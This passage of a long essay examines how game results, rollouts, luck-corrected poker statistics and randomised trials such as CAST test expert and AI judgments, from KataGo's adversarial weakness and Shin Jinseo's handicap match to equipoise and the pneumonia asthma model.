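Zen's 60% might be luck. Other pairings in the same data have between 63 and 133 games each, and by the sample-size formula it takes about 200 games to show reliably that a player who scores 60% is the better one. But Elo would predict this pairing badly even if Zen and the value-only version were equal. Suppose the policy-only version beats Zen 99% of the time instead of always. That would put it about 800 points above Zen, and the value-only version is about 150 points above the policy-only one. By Elo, the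 value-only version should then beat Zen in more than 99% of their games, but it won 40%.

The last column uses an extension of Elo in which each player has a rating r and two more numbers, a and b. The logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j becomes

r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j,

with the ratings rescaled to suit natural logarithms. The two extra terms can favour i against one opponent and count against i with another, which is what a cycle needs. This version predicts all three winners correctly. But it has to learn a and b from games between the players, so it couldn't have warned anyone about KataGo's weakness before an opponent existed that exploited it.

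Whether a cycle appears depends on which players are included. The AlphaGo versions form no cycle among themselves, but one appears when Zen is added. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) similarly reports that the AlphaGo programs rank in a clear order, while a wide variety of players on a 3-by-3 board produces strong cycles. Developers who rate an engine only against its earlier versions and close relatives are therefore likely to see only steady progress.

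The underlying problem is that a win rate is an average over opponents. If s(q) is KataGo's expected score against opponent q, and w(q) is the share of its games against q, then

average strength = the sum of w(q) × s(q) over all opponents,

worst-case strength = the lowest s(q) of any opponent.

If one opponent in 10,000 used the attack and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Playing more games against ordinary opponents makes the average more precise but gives almost no information about the worst-case score. KataGo's results against an adversary put an upper limit on that score. At 4,096 simulations per move, the 2022 KataGo's worst-case score was about 2.7% or lower.

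This rules out the claim that KataGo is safe to rely on against every opponent or in every position. I don't think it overturns the weaker claim that KataGo plays Go better than people do, because that claim is about games against opponents who are trying to play well, and the evidence for it is still good.

### KataGo against perfect play

KataGo also makes mistakes when no opponent is trying to exploit it. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on Go endgames that a computer can solve exactly. In these positions, stones that can't be captured divide the board into small, separate areas. The solver works out each area separately and combines the results to find the correct winner and every winning move. As with a tablebase, researchers can use these results to check KataGo's moves without relying on an expert.

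The hardest positions were 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake can lose the game. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 simulations.

The researchers also had KataGo play out such endgames against the solver, with 500 simulations per move. In an easier collection, with only a few points still at stake, it kept every win. In another, which they built by following perfect play through nine problems from the book, it had a forced win at the start of each game but failed to win 9.2% of them.

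More search didn't reliably help. As the researchers increased the search from 100 to 102,400 simulations, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one as the search continued. In another, it never chose the only winning move, and it estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% throughout.

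These are puzzles with a margin of half a point, so KataGo won't lose 9% of its won endgames in normal play. Humans would probably do worse on the puzzles, though the study didn't test any. The results do show that an engine can be better than every human and still misjudge a position that has a definite answer.

### Two stones against Shin Jinseo

In July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, KataGo played three games in Seoul against Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human. Shin said beforehand that beating an AI in an even game was currently impossible, so he took Black with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

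The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move, in which it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations, and it had to stop computing during Shin's turns.

| Date | Result for Shin | Moves | Engine's estimate of his chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
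| 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 | Above 99%, then collapsed |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 | Fell to 89% at one stage |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 | Never below 95% |

Shin's lead in the first game began to shrink around move 70, according to Tiền Phong's *Một 'bước đi thần thánh' vượt xa trí tuệ nhân tạo*. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he struggled with an unfamiliar approach to one of his corners, then miscalculated in the lower right. In the second game he chose a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves, leaving KataGo less room to complicate the game. In the third he avoided difficult fights and concentrated on territory.

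### What the 99% meant

Broadcasters gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before he had made a move. If that were correct, he would have lost at least one game out of three only 3% of the time. There was other evidence against the 99% figure. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin said he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones, and many experts thought even one win would be a success.

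KataGo's value network predicts the results of self-play, so the engine wasn't necessarily wrong. A figure of 99% means that KataGo with two extra stones should beat KataGo without them about 99 times in 100. It isn't Shin's chance of winning, because he makes mistakes that KataGo wouldn't. Shin seems to have understood this, since Tiền Phong quotes him as saying that falling below 98% is very dangerous.

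To convert KataGo's win rate into a human's chance of winning, someone would have to collect many games in which professionals play KataGo from positions it rates at 99%, and count the professionals' wins.

The same point may partly explain KataGo's confidence against the adversary. If KataGo played both sides of a game with a surrounded ring, the attacker might also miss the capture, and the side with the ring might go on to win. The 99% estimate could then be about right for a game between two copies of KataGo, even though it was badly wrong for the game against the adversary.

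It could also explain why, as Shin told reporters, the AI doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A human who is losing may try a dubious move and hope that the opponent goes wrong. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will reply as KataGo would, so it rates such moves as likely to fail. A program that modelled Shin's likely mistakes, much as the adversary modelled KataGo's, might do better when giving him two stones.

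### What three handicap games can show

Shin won two of his three games with two stones, so the 95% confidence interval for his true win rate at this handicap runs from 9% to 99%. He said that he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

The result counts against the most pessimistic forecasts. The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought a human might need six stones. A player who needs six stones for an even game should have very little chance with two. If Shin had a 5% chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been less than 1%. These odds apply to KataGo at 20 seconds per move, and it would have been stronger with more time.

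The match provides no direct evidence about even games. It didn't test KataGo's worst case either, since reports describe normal openings, fights and territory, and no attempt to use the ring. Pelrine, who is far weaker than Shin at ordinary Go, gave an older KataGo bot nine stones and won. So the handicap needed for a fair game between a human and an engine depends heavily on whether the human plays good Go or exploits that engine's particular weakness.

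It would take about 100 games to measure Shin's win rate at two stones to within ten percentage points, and the second game alone lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes.

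## Backgammon, poker and Generals.io: results with luck in them

Chess and Go involve no luck, but three games against Shin Jinseo still left a wide margin of error. The dice in backgammon and the cards in poker make the better player lose even more often. Results in these games can still show that experts were wrong, because luck averages out over many games as long as it doesn't depend on who is playing.

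### Rollouts and an opening habit

In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board in opposite directions, moving as the dice allow. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end. The winner gets one point, or two (a gammon) if the loser hasn't taken any checkers off the board. A position's equity is the average number of points a player can expect from it.

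A backgammon program compares two moves with rollouts. It plays out the position after each move thousands of times, with new dice rolls each time, and compares the average results. This is the direct test described for AlphaGo's move 37, except that the dice make the games differ.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how a rollout changed the way experts played three opening rolls. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had used the 1 in a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", which means moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent will often hit that checker, but if it isn't hit, the player can quickly build a strong position. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published a rollout by TD-Gammon, a neural network that Tesauro had trained by self-play. The slot did worse than the "split", which uses the 1 to advance one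 of the two rearmost checkers. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995 the split had almost entirely replaced the slot in tournaments.

TD-Gammon also chose a different play in a position from the 1988 World Cup final. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had rolled double 4, and three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved of his play. TD-Gammon made two of Sylvester's four moves but used the other two to advance his rear checkers, which players traditionally thought was wrong. In TD-Gammon's rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point more than Sylvester's.

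### How precise is a rollout?

A tenth of a point is small compared with the luck in a single game. Suppose that the two sides are about even and that a quarter of the games end in a gammon. The average squared result is

0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 2² = 1.75,

so the standard deviation of one game is √1.75, or 1.32 points. After 5,000 games, the average has a standard error of 1.32/√5,000 = 0.019 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.026. A lead of 0.1 is almost four standard errors, far too much to put down to the dice.

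The sample-size formula from the first section gives about 2,700 games with each play to reliably detect a difference of 0.1, and about 270,000 to detect a difference of 0.01. No human could play even 2,700 games from one position, which is probably why experts could agree on a mistake for decades.

The dice don't bias a rollout, but the program's own mistakes might, as in the test of move 37. Playing more games won't correct this. Tesauro reports that the problem seemed minor. Players had found that even programs of intermediate strength gave reliable rollouts in most normal positions, though less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. One reason may be that errors cancel when the program compares similar positions. TD-Gammon's estimates of equity were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but by about the same amount for two similar positions, so it still ranked them correctly.

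Rollouts gave clearer evidence about which moves were good than matches gave about how well TD-Gammon played. The program lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players in 1991, and a later version lost a 40-game session to Robertie by one point. Over 40 games the standard error is at least 0.21 points per game, and higher if the players double the stakes. The later version could therefore have been 0.4 points per game better or worse than Robertie. Robertie estimated that the best program of the 1970s would lose only 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players, so 40 games would hardly have been enough to distinguish that program from a champion.

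Dice may also have made self-play safer. Tesauro warned that without dice, a program might explore only a few kinds of position and learn a terrible strategy that still works when it plays itself. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, discovered 27 years later, looks like a mild case of this.

### Subtracting luck in poker

Human poker players can't play hundreds of thousands of hands in an afternoon, so researchers try to learn more from each hand. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and bets on having the best hand once five shared cards are on the table. Researchers measure results per hand in thousandths of a big blind, which is a bet that one player has to make before seeing any cards.

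In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands of poker over seven days against a program called Claudico, which lost by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider this a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, note that it was on the edge of statistical significance. In their own games between programs, the standard deviation of a single hand was about 13 big blinds. At that standard deviation, the average result over 80,000 hands has a standard error of about 46 thousandths of a big blind, so a loss of 90 thousandths is just under two standard errors.

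AIVAT, the method they propose, subtracts an estimate of the luck from each result. Before looking at the results, the evaluator fixes a guess of how much each possible deal is worth to the player. After each hand, the evaluator adds a correction:

correction = average guess before the deal − guess for the cards actually dealt.

Adjusting for luck takes chips away from a player who got good cards and gives chips to one who got bad cards. In a made-up game, a player is equally likely to get a strong or a weak hand, and on average wins 12 chips with the strong one and loses 8 with the weak one.

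| | Strong hand | Weak hand | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual result | +12 | −8 | +2 |
| Corrected, with guesses of +10 and −10 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Corrected, with guesses of +6 and 0 | +9 | −5 | +2 |

With the good guesses, the average guess before the deal is 0, so the corrections are −10 and +10, which remove all the luck of the deal. With the poor guesses, the average is 3 and the corrections are −3 and +3, which remove less of the luck but leave the player's average at 2. Corrections always average zero over the possible deals, so poor guesses make the method less precise without favouring either player.

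This works only because the evaluator knows the probability of each deal. A poker program also chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, so AIVAT can correct for those choices in the same way. Opponents can't see the program's cards and would have bet the same way if it had held others, so AIVAT can also average the result over all the cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to hold them given its bets.

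In a million hands between two copies of a program, Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to cut the standard deviation from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduces it to about a tenth. Correcting only for the cards saves about a third of the hands. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT worked even better with a stronger program, DeepStack.

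### Pluribus lost chips and still won

The usual examples of superhuman poker play are two programs from Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus and Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus beat four top professionals in two-player games totaling 120,000 hands over 20 days. Pluribus plays against five opponents at once, and Brown and Sandholm (2019) used AIVAT and far fewer hands to evaluate it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than a million dollars.

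| Pluribus's result | Thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips won or lost | −70 | 88 |
| After AIVAT | +48 | 25 |

Pluribus lost chips at the table, about $7 a hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. Facebook AI's *pluribus first ai to beat pros in 6 player poker* states that it would have won about $5 a hand at the same rate, but that figure is corrected for luck.

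The correction turns a loss into a win, which is some reason for suspicion, but its size is unremarkable. The two figures differ by 118, and the luck that AIVAT removed has a standard error of roughly √(88² − 25²) = 84, so Pluribus would have had luck at least this bad about one time in twelve. The corrected win is 1.92 standard errors above zero. A break-even player would do that well less than 3% of the time, but the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from −1 to 97 and just includes zero. I think this is decent evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals on average, though much weaker than the evidence for chess and Go engines. Without AIVAT, the same precision would have taken about 124,000 hands.

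The correction can also be abused, so the guesses have to be fixed before anyone sees the data. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took the same 10,000 hands and chose the guesses after seeing the results. With one set of guesses, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths per hand, which is impossible because every chip won is a chip someone else lost. They could also produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct and that they know of no real evaluation that broke this rule.

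### Generals.io: 189–67 and 32–18

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. The map and starting positions vary by chance from game to game.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program from scratch by self-play, using only wins and losses. They entered it in the public rankings, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games between 8 April and 8 June 2026. The site's matchmaker chose the opponents.

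Against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, the program won 189 games and lost 67, a lead of 180 Elo points that luck can't plausibly explain. Against shimatetsu, the other leading human, it won 32 and lost 18. An equal player would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Both records include games played after the two months, up to 20 September. Within the two months, the program's score against shimatetsu was 25–17, which an equal player would match or beat about 14% of the time. It won the later games 7–1. If the researchers had decided when to stop counting after seeing those results, the 3% would be too low.

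The researchers also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the two months, played by 14,616 people and programs. To find the margin of error, they resampled whole days:

1. They gave every player 1,500 points, replayed the games in order with Elo's updating rule, and noted the program's lead over the best other player.
2. They drew 62 days at random from the 62 days in the data, so that some days appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated all the ratings.
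3. They repeated this 20,000 times and counted how often some other player was level or ahead.

Someone who is tired, or who plays the same opponent all evening, produces a run of related results. Sampling whole days of games keeps such runs together, while sampling games one at a time would treat each result as independent. Sampling by day still misses any slump that lasts a week.

| K in Elo's rule | Program's lead | Another player level or ahead |
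| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% |

With a K of 40, a rating reflects only the last ten games or so, and among thousands of players someone is usually on a lucky streak. Counting only the 571 players with at least 100 games lowers the last two figures to 3% and 11%. Under a different rating system, OpenSkill, the program had a 98 to 99% chance of being better than all of these regular players. This chance fell to between 65 and 72% when the researchers assumed that ratings become less certain while a player is inactive.

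Straka and colleagues therefore call the program "superhuman" on the basis of four records together. The program was first in all ten of the site's weekly rankings, but the site's scores tend to rise as a player completes more games, and the program played far more than its rivals. The recalculated ratings start everyone equally but depend on choices such as K. The results against specific champions don't depend on a rating formula, but a program can beat two people and still struggle against a third. The fourth record helps here because it covers human opponents in every rating range. The program won clearly more than half its games in each range, including 110 of 158 against those rated 100 or higher.

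All four records come from overlapping sets of games, so they aren't independent confirmations, but they make it unlikely that the conclusion depends on one convenient measure. Unlike KataGo, the program didn't face an opponent trained to exploit it in these games, although Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for a weakness.

### Why more games remove luck but not bias

Noise, such as the effect of dice, is error that averages zero, so it shrinks as the number of games grows. Confounding is error that doesn't average out, because something that affects the result also affects the choice being judged.

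Suppose someone had compared the slot and the split using tournament records instead of a rollout. Assume the two plays are equally good, but strong players, who gain an average of 0.2 points per game, make 70% of the splits and 30% of the slots. Weak players, who lose an average of 0.2, make the rest. The split then averages 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.08 points and the slot −0.08, a false difference of 0.16. Increasing the sample from 1,000 games of each play to 100,000 reduces the standard error from 0.06 to 0.006 but leaves the false difference at 0.16, so the wrong answer only looks more certain. A rollout avoids this because the same program plays on after both moves.

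AIVAT can't remove this kind of error either, since it requires the probability of each event it corrects for. The rules of poker determine those probabilities for the cards, but the chance that a doctor will prescribe a drug isn't set by any rule. Dice give every player the same odds, whereas doctors choose a treatment based on the patient's condition, which also affects whether the patient survives.

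## Heart-rhythm drugs: a trial that overruled expert practice

A randomised trial prevents this kind of confounding by assigning treatments at random. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, settled an argument between doctors much as a rollout settles one between backgammon players. It tested drugs that many cardiologists were already giving to heart attack survivors. The drugs steadied the heartbeat as expected, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

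### Why cardiologists trusted the drugs

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra, early beats. Survivors with more of these beats had about four times the death rate, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats better than older drugs, and patients tolerated them better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for serious rhythm disorders. During the 1980s, doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, believing that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

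The number of extra beats was a surrogate outcome, a quicker measure that stands in for the one that matters. A portable recorder can count the beats in a day or so, while comparing death rates takes hundreds of patients and many months. But a drug's total effect on deaths is

effect through fewer extra beats + effect through everything else.

Counting extra beats doesn't measure a drug's other effects, which can include setting off new and more dangerous rhythms. Reducing the extra beats also might not prevent any deaths if they are only a sign of the heart damage that kills patients. Go commentators also relied on a surrogate when they counted territory, while AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning.

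A surrogate can also miss a benefit. Maloney (1989) points out in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

Experts agreed less than it seemed. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises Bennett Holman's research on a conference that the FDA and drug companies organised to decide what evidence new rhythm drugs would need. On Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the panel had company support and prevented critical discussion of whether suppressing extra beats saves lives. The FDA accepted suppression as sufficient evidence, although several of its members acknowledged that it didn't guarantee a benefit. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death,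 had warned that only a minority of patients needed the treatment.

*The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) describes a trial of a similar drug, completed in 1980, in which nine men died on the drug and one on placebo. If the groups were equal in size and the drug harmless, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The researchers didn't publish the trial until 1993, so almost nobody saw this early warning.

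Doctors could hardly have noticed the harm in their own practices. At the death rates CAST later measured, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them. Each death would have looked like the result of heart disease.

### How CAST tested the drugs

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored the trial. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. They had mild symptoms at most. The trial worked like this:

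1. Each patient tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until the doctors found one that removed at least 80% of the extra beats.
2. Patients left the study if no drug did this or if they couldn't tolerate the drugs. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had started and 1,727 had qualified.
3. Chance assigned each remaining patient either to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which.
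4. The investigators counted deaths.

CAST was a severe test of the surrogate because every patient in the comparison had already responded well to a drug by that measure.

The investigators published the first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Preliminary report* (1989). DeMets and Friedman give the final count, published in the same journal in 1991, which includes late reports and eight patients whom doctors resuscitated after a cardiac arrest.

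| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients, 1989 report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Patients, final count | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 figures, the death rate was 4.6 percentage points higher on the drugs, or one extra death for about every 22 patients who took them. The difference is almost four standard errors. Detecting it takes only about 365 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula from the first section. The investigators had planned for 4,400 patients because they were looking for a smaller effect in the opposite direction, a 30% fall in sudden deaths.

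The trial's main outcome was death from arrhythmia, which requires someone to judge whether arrhythmia caused each death. Counting all deaths requires no such judgment, so total deaths meet the first condition for a clean outcome, and the result was the same. An AI system graded in 1988 against the prescriptions of doctors who favoured the drugs would have lost a mark each time it withheld them from a patient those doctors would have treated.

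Few patients had received moricizine, and early results slightly favoured it, so the trial continued with that drug alone. All patients had originally taken active drugs during the first step, so nobody could tell how many of the deaths in that period the drugs had caused. The investigators corrected this flaw by randomly assigning patients to moricizine or placebo from the first dose. Within two weeks, 17 patients had died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

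CAST couldn't measure the harm to the whole country. Maloney cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide in April 1989. Multiplying that number by the trial's excess death rate gives about 9,000 deaths in ten months, but many of these people had different, often milder, rhythm problems from the trial's patients. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) compared national death rates from coronary disease with sales of the drugs. It found no rise in deaths when sales peaked, and its margin of error ruled out the 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year that had been claimed. The trial's result applies to patients like those it enrolled, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

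### Was it wrong to give a placebo?

CAST corrected experts in the same way as game results did. But a chess program that loses can play again, whereas by spring 1989, 34 more patients had died in the trial's drug group than in its placebo group.

Before the results came in, many doctors thought the placebo group was the one in danger. Prasad and Cifu (2011), in *Medical Reversal*, report that recruitment suffered because some doctors refused to accept a 50% chance that their patients would not get the drugs. Van De Graaff (2009), in *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, says that prominent cardiologists called withholding them malpractice. A blog post, *Should You Trust Your Doctor?* (2007), summarises a book by Philip Hilts in which doctors accuse the trial's leader of immorality for withholding them. The last two accounts are second-hand, and Van De Graaff gets the trial's dates wrong, but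 both fit the recruitment problem that Prasad and Cifu describe.

The doctors' objection assumed that suppressing extra beats saved lives, which earlier trials had not shown and this trial was meant to test. Still, doctors can't randomise every treatment that lacks a perfect trial, since nobody would leave half the patients with severe bleeding untreated. They need a standard for how much doubt justifies a randomised trial.

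### Equipoise

The usual standard is equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had an older, stricter version. *The intellectual challenges and emotional consequences of equipoise* recounts his view that a doctor should enrol a patient only if the doctor had no preference between the treatments. Few doctors are that neutral, and one encouraging result can give them a preference.

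The philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a more practical version in his 1987 paper *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*. It requires honest disagreement among experts, which he called clinical equipoise. A doctor who prefers one treatment may still enrol patients if she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also have a good chance of settling the disagreement.

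Many doctors find this hard to act on. *Challenges of Recruiting Patients Into Group-Based Stroke Rehabilitation Research* describes speech therapists who strongly believed that a singing group would help people who had lost language after a stroke. Some refused to refer patients to a trial of it because about half of those patients would not get a place. Freedman would answer that a belief other competent therapists don't share isn't yet medical knowledge. This answers the ethical worry, but a trial still fails if too few doctors accept that argument.

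The ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject equipoise altogether. They argue that it applies the ethics of treatment to research, which aims to learn something for future patients. In their view, a trial is acceptable if it has scientific value, reasonable risks and participants' informed consent, even if one group receives care that experts think is worse. Defenders of equipoise reply that patients trust their doctors not to knowingly offer them inferior care, and that doctors still have a duty not to do so after a patient signs a consent form.

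CAST raises another problem for Freedman's standard. If every expert had believed in the drugs, the standard would seem to forbid the trial that proved them wrong, because there would have been no disagreement. One reply is that equipoise depends on evidence, so agreement without evidence doesn't end it. *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials*, a review of 48 articles on COVID-19 treatments, takes this position and supports starting a trial of a new treatment when there is a plausible rationale and no definitive evidence that the treatment works. Equipoise ends once the results are so clear that "no open-minded clinician" who knew them would favour the worse treatment. CAST easily meets this standard, and it also meets Freedman's if Holman is right that cardiologists disagreed in private.

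### Recommendations that no doctor would choose

When an AI system sides with some competent doctors against others, the doctors' disagreement already justifies a trial. A medical equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37 is much harder to test, because doctors have good reason to refuse to randomise patients to a treatment that every expert thinks is harmful. Yet only a test of such a recommendation could show that all the experts are wrong.

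In CAST, placebo was the option that went against expert practice, like a strange move in a game, but the trial still went ahead. It helped that nobody had shown the drugs to save lives, that the patients had few symptoms to relieve, and that the disputed option was to do less. An AI system would face much stronger objections if it advised against a treatment supported by good trial evidence, or in favour of one that nobody had ever given.

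In silent running, a hospital runs a system on real patients without showing its output to the people treating them. This tests the system's predictions, such as which patients will die within a year, and its advice can't harm anyone because nobody follows it. But silent running can't show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody gave, so it fails the second condition for a clean outcome. If a few doctors did give the treatment, they chose who got it, which brings back confounding.

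Silent running can still help to start a trial, because experts can study the strange recommendations afterwards. Fan Hui saw the point of move 37 after about ten seconds. If some specialists came to favour a recommendation after studying it, their disagreement with the others would justify a trial but not routine use, because specialists had also believed the theory about extra beats.

*Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* describes trials built into ordinary care, in which doctors offer randomised treatment when they don't know what is best. Many doctors declined to take part, and many patients wanted their doctor to choose for them. Suppose an AI system advises on 1,000 patients, agrees with all the experts on 800, sides with some of them on 170 and contradicts them all on 30. Trials limited to cases where experts disagree with each other could test the AI's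 advice on the 170 but not on the 30, because the experts agree with each other about those patients.

Some of those 30 might be less objectionable than they look. In *Clinical reasoning in pragmatic trial randomization*, anaesthetists explained how they decided whether a patient could enter a trial comparing two kinds of anaesthetic. They looked for reasons why either might be dangerous, and allowed randomisation when they were confident that both were safe. By that standard, doctors could agree to test a recommendation they all thought pointless, but not one they thought dangerous.

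Researchers can run a trial in stages, starting with a few patients and a treatment they can quickly reverse, then enrolling more if nothing goes wrong. But small stages can rule out only very large harms. If none of the first 30 patients dies, the true death rate could still be almost 10%, the upper 95% confidence limit. CAST itself followed a pilot study that divided about 500 patients among four drugs and a placebo and showed no major toxicity.

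The stages could also move from ordinary recommendations to stranger ones. If a system had repeatedly beaten doctors in trials where they disagreed, its record would be some reason to test a recommendation that they all rejected. That record would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because KataGo also had an excellent record and still misjudged ring-shaped groups.

An independent monitoring board can look at the results while a trial is running and recommend stopping it. Each extra look raises the chance of a false finding, which reaches 8.3% when results are tested at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, according to course notes from the University of Washington. Boards therefore set boundaries in advance that require stronger evidence from early results.

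CAST's designers had planned to test only for a benefit. Before there were any results, the board added a boundary for harm, as a guide rather than a binding rule. A trial of an AI recommendation would need a boundary for harm too, since its designers would also be hoping for a benefit.

The board first saw figures in September 1988, with the groups labelled X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19. If the treatments were equally dangerous, a split that uneven would happen less than one time in a thousand. The board thought 22 deaths were too few and chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs.

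In hindsight, the 3–19 split had crossed the boundary for harm. But some clinics had been slow to report deaths, and the complete split for that date was 10–22, which would not have crossed it. If the treatments were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20. Had the board stopped the trial in September, its evidence could have weakened as the missing reports came in.

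By March 1989 the board knew which group was which, and in April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The trial had by then recorded only about 15% of the deaths it was designed to observe. If it had enrolled all 4,400 patients and given half of them these two drugs, the same death rates would have meant about 100 extra deaths in ten months instead of 34.

DeMets and Friedman also describe the risk of stopping a trial too soon. If the evidence doesn't convince doctors, they may continue the harmful treatment, and more patients will die outside the trial than stopping early saved within it. CAST's evidence was convincing enough to change practice. Sales of this class of drugs fell by 75% after the results came out, according to the 1997 study of flecainide and encainide sales.

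## Pneumonia: outcomes changed by treatment

CAST could show what the rhythm drugs did because patients were randomly assigned to take them. Most medical records come from ordinary care, in which doctors give the most treatment to the patients they worry about most. A pneumonia project in the 1990s shows what can go wrong when a computer learns from such records. Several models were good at predicting death, an outcome that can be recorded without expert judgment, but one of them also predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

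### Eight models and a strange rule

Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and researchers wanted to find out which patients could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals. The records contained 46 facts about each patient from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did, but a patient who went home and died there counted as a survivor.

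The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the patients, including a neural network, a set of if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors. They tested each model on the other 4,352 patients by counting deaths among those with the lowest predicted risk. Of the 30% with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other, and proving that any of them beat logistic regression would have required at least 27,000 patients.

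The asthma rule isn't in the 1997 paper. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the project decided against using its neural networks on patients. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The rule-based model was less accurate than the neural network, but people could read its rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death. The researchers concluded that the neural network must have learned this too, and they couldn't inspect it for similar mistakes. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct its weight by hand.

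Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, the project's doctors thought the rule was probably a real pattern in the data. Hospitals probably admitted asthmatic patients immediately, possibly to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

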